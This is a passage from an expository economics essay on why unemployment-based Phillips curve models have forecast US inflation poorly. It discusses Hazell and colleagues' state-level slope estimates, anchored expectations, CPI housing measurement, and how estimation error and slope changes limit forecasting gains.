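Measuring the slope well doesn't guarantee better forecasts. If Hazell and colleagues are right, the unemployment equations of the early 1980s forecast well partly because their slopes were wrong. In the example above, a forecaster who knows the true slope of −0.3 but doesn't foresee the change in expectations predicts that inflation will fall by 1.2 points, which is two points too little. Using the misleading slope of −0.8 instead predicts the fall exactly.

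The equation's misleading slope gives exact forecasts only while expectations keep moving with unemployment. Once expectations are anchored, the same rise in unemployment lowers inflation by only 1.2 points, but the equation still predicts a fall of 3.2 points.

This helps explain why inflation fell so little after 2008. To apply their results to core CPI, Hazell and colleagues combined the slope for local goods and services with a separate estimate for rents, which respond about four times as strongly to unemployment. Their figures imply that each extra point of unemployment keeps core inflation about 0.34 points lower. A five-point unemployment gap would therefore hold inflation 1.7 points below its expected long-run rate, whereas under an accelerationist curve inflation would fall further every year. By this measure, inflation after 2008 fell no less than the rise in unemployment implied.

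Anchoring alone is a less convincing explanation for the forecast failures of the 1990s. Long-run expectations settled near their current level only around 1998, several years after inflation forecasts based on unemployment began to fail. Until then, expectations drifted down while unemployment also fell, which would have reversed the earlier relationship between unemployment and inflation.

Long-term inflation expectations and low unemployment do not explain the 2021–2022 surge. Professional forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations stayed below 3%, and at a slope of −0.34, unemployment one point below normal adds only about a third of a point to inflation. Short-term expectations were not anchored, and in Jiang's data they approached 8% in 2022, but actual inflation had already risen by then.

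The way BLS measured housing may also have contributed to the early success of inflation forecasts that used unemployment. Before 1983, the CPI included mortgage costs, so the interest rates the Fed was using to fight inflation directly affected measured inflation. When rates fell during the 1982 recession, so did this part of the CPI. The PCE index did not have this problem. In Stock and Watson's 2008 results for 1977–1984, adding unemployment to the AR model reduced the RMSE by 12% for the CPI but only 4% for the PCE index. In 1985–1992, after BLS switched to rents, the reductions were 12% and 14%. The measurement problem would produce this pattern, but differences of this size could also be due to chance.

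### Did the slope change?

In a keynote talk, Nakamura (2022), who worked on the state study, contrasted two accounts of the past forty years. In one, the Fed under Volcker lowered inflation by moving along a steep Phillips curve, which later flattened. In the other, the curve always had a modest slope, and Volcker lowered inflation by bringing down expectations, which then became anchored.

National data seem to favor a change in slope. Stock and Watson's 2019 study, whose results Hazell and colleagues reproduce, related the yearly change in inflation to the unemployment gap. The slope was −0.67 for 1960–1983 and −0.03 for 2000–2019. The later figure is not simply the result of too little data, because the state data with national movements included give a slope of −0.01 after 1990 with a standard error of only 0.025. The relationship between unemployment and inflation really was close to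 flat, and the dispute is over the cause.

The curve itself may also have flattened because firms change their prices less often, which is the reason Ball and Mazumder gave. American firms' price changes have become about 40% less frequent since the early 1980s, and Hazell and colleagues accept this as a possible reason for the modest flattening they find.

Hazell and colleagues' state-level slope estimates of −0.20 and −0.09 have standard errors of about 0.11 and 0.06, so the curve could have flattened considerably or not at all. Their equation fits worst in the Volcker years, when inflation was far above what unemployment and long-run expectations implied. They suggest that oil shocks caused the gap.

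National data alone are unlikely to settle the question. According to Hazell and colleagues, a 2014 review by Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock found that reasonable choices of data, period and equation were as likely to give a slope with the wrong sign as the right one. Comparing states avoids some of these problems, but it removes the national changes in expectations that a forecaster of American inflation needs to predict.

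### How much could unemployment add?

Even a forecaster who knows the slope and the NAIRU exactly can gain only as much as slack contributes to inflation. If the benchmark forecast contains none of the information in the unemployment gap, the best achievable result is

*RMSE with unemployment = √(benchmark RMSE² − (slope × standard deviation of the gap)²)*

The table applies this to two illustrative cases. The benchmark RMSEs are from the UC-SV model's CPI forecasts for 1993–2000 and 1977–1984. The slopes, shown without their minus signs, are roughly those of the lines Atkeson and Ohanian fitted to later and earlier data, if both lines imply a NAIRU of 6%. The standard deviations of the gap are assumptions.

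| | Calm inflation, flat curve | Volatile inflation, steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.125 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark RMSE | 0.68 | 2.35 |
| Best RMSE with unemployment | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| Largest possible reduction | 2% | 8% |
| Years of data needed to break even | 29 | 6 |

The last row accounts for having to estimate the slope. If the estimate is wrong by 0.1 and the gap is two points, the forecast is off by 0.2 points. On average, estimation error adds (standard error × standard deviation of the gap)² to the mean squared error, while using the true slope would subtract (slope × standard deviation of the gap)². Adding unemployment therefore improves the forecast on average only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate.

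In the calm case, ten years of data give a standard error of about 0.21, well above the slope of 0.125. The forecaster would do better to ignore unemployment, even though it affects inflation. Using unemployment starts to improve the forecast only after about 29 years of a stable relationship, compared with six in the volatile case. These figures assume one independent observation a year and a known NAIRU, so in practice it would probably take longer.

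In Stock and Watson's 2007 equations for the GDP deflator, the unemployment coefficient was −0.37 (standard error 0.26) for 1960–1983 and −0.10 (standard error 0.15) for 1984–2004, so only the earlier estimate exceeded its standard error in size. Together, the unemployment terms explained about 10% of the variation that past inflation left unexplained in the earlier period and 4% in the later one. Even without estimation error, adding them would reduce the RMSE by only about 5% and 2%, respectively.

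A small signal is a good explanation for 2001–2007, when adding unemployment to the AR model hardly changed the accuracy of its CPI forecasts. It also fits Barnichon and Shapiro's finding that between 2005 and 2019 it hardly mattered which measure of slack a forecaster used. They conclude that only large movements in inflation can show which measure is best.

But a small signal can't explain the large forecasting losses of 1993–2000, when the equation must have predicted large movements in inflation that did not happen. The signal wasn't small after 2008 either. Even at a slope of −0.125, the five-point rise in unemployment should have lowered inflation by 0.6 points.

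### When the relationship changes faster than a regression can learn

An outdated slope can produce losses in accuracy nearly as large as those of 1993–2000. Suppose the true slope in the calm case has fallen to 0.125 but the forecaster still uses 0.6. The RMSE rises from 0.68 to 0.82, 21% above the benchmark's. For core CPI, the benchmark's RMSE was only 0.31, and the same mistake raises the RMSE to 0.55, 78% above the benchmark's. The unemployment model's actual RMSEs in 1993–2000 were 28% and 92% above the benchmark's. The similarity doesn't prove the slope had changed, because an outdated NAIRU could cause errors just as large.

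When the slope of the Phillips curve changes, regression estimates are slow to reflect it. Suppose the slope fell from 0.6 to 0.125 at the start of 1984, and a forecaster estimates it using all the data since 1960. After ten years the estimate is still about 0.53, and after twenty it is 0.47. Observations with large unemployment gaps have the most influence on a regression, and in this example the gaps were larger before 1984, so the old data continue to dominate the estimate.

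By 1994, a forecaster who uses only the latest ten years of data has dropped the years when the old slope held. But the standard error of the estimated slope is then about 0.21, again too large for a slope of 0.125 to improve the forecast. The long sample gives a more precise estimate, but of the old slope rather than the current one.

A forecasting equation can change even if unemployment's effect does not, because the weights on past inflation can shift too. In 2007, Stock and Watson used their preferred pattern for those weights and found a significant change in 1984 in three of four versions of their equation. They found no significant change in the coefficient on the unemployment or output gap in any version.

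Instability in the relationship fits the 1990s best, and it also fits the pandemic years, when inflation responded more strongly to a tight labor market than earlier data had suggested. The explanation is weak because economists can invoke it after almost any forecast failure, as with the 1994 break in Clark and McCracken's simulations. It also doesn't explain why the relationship changed. Better monetary policy, anchored expectations and less frequent price changes could each be the cause.
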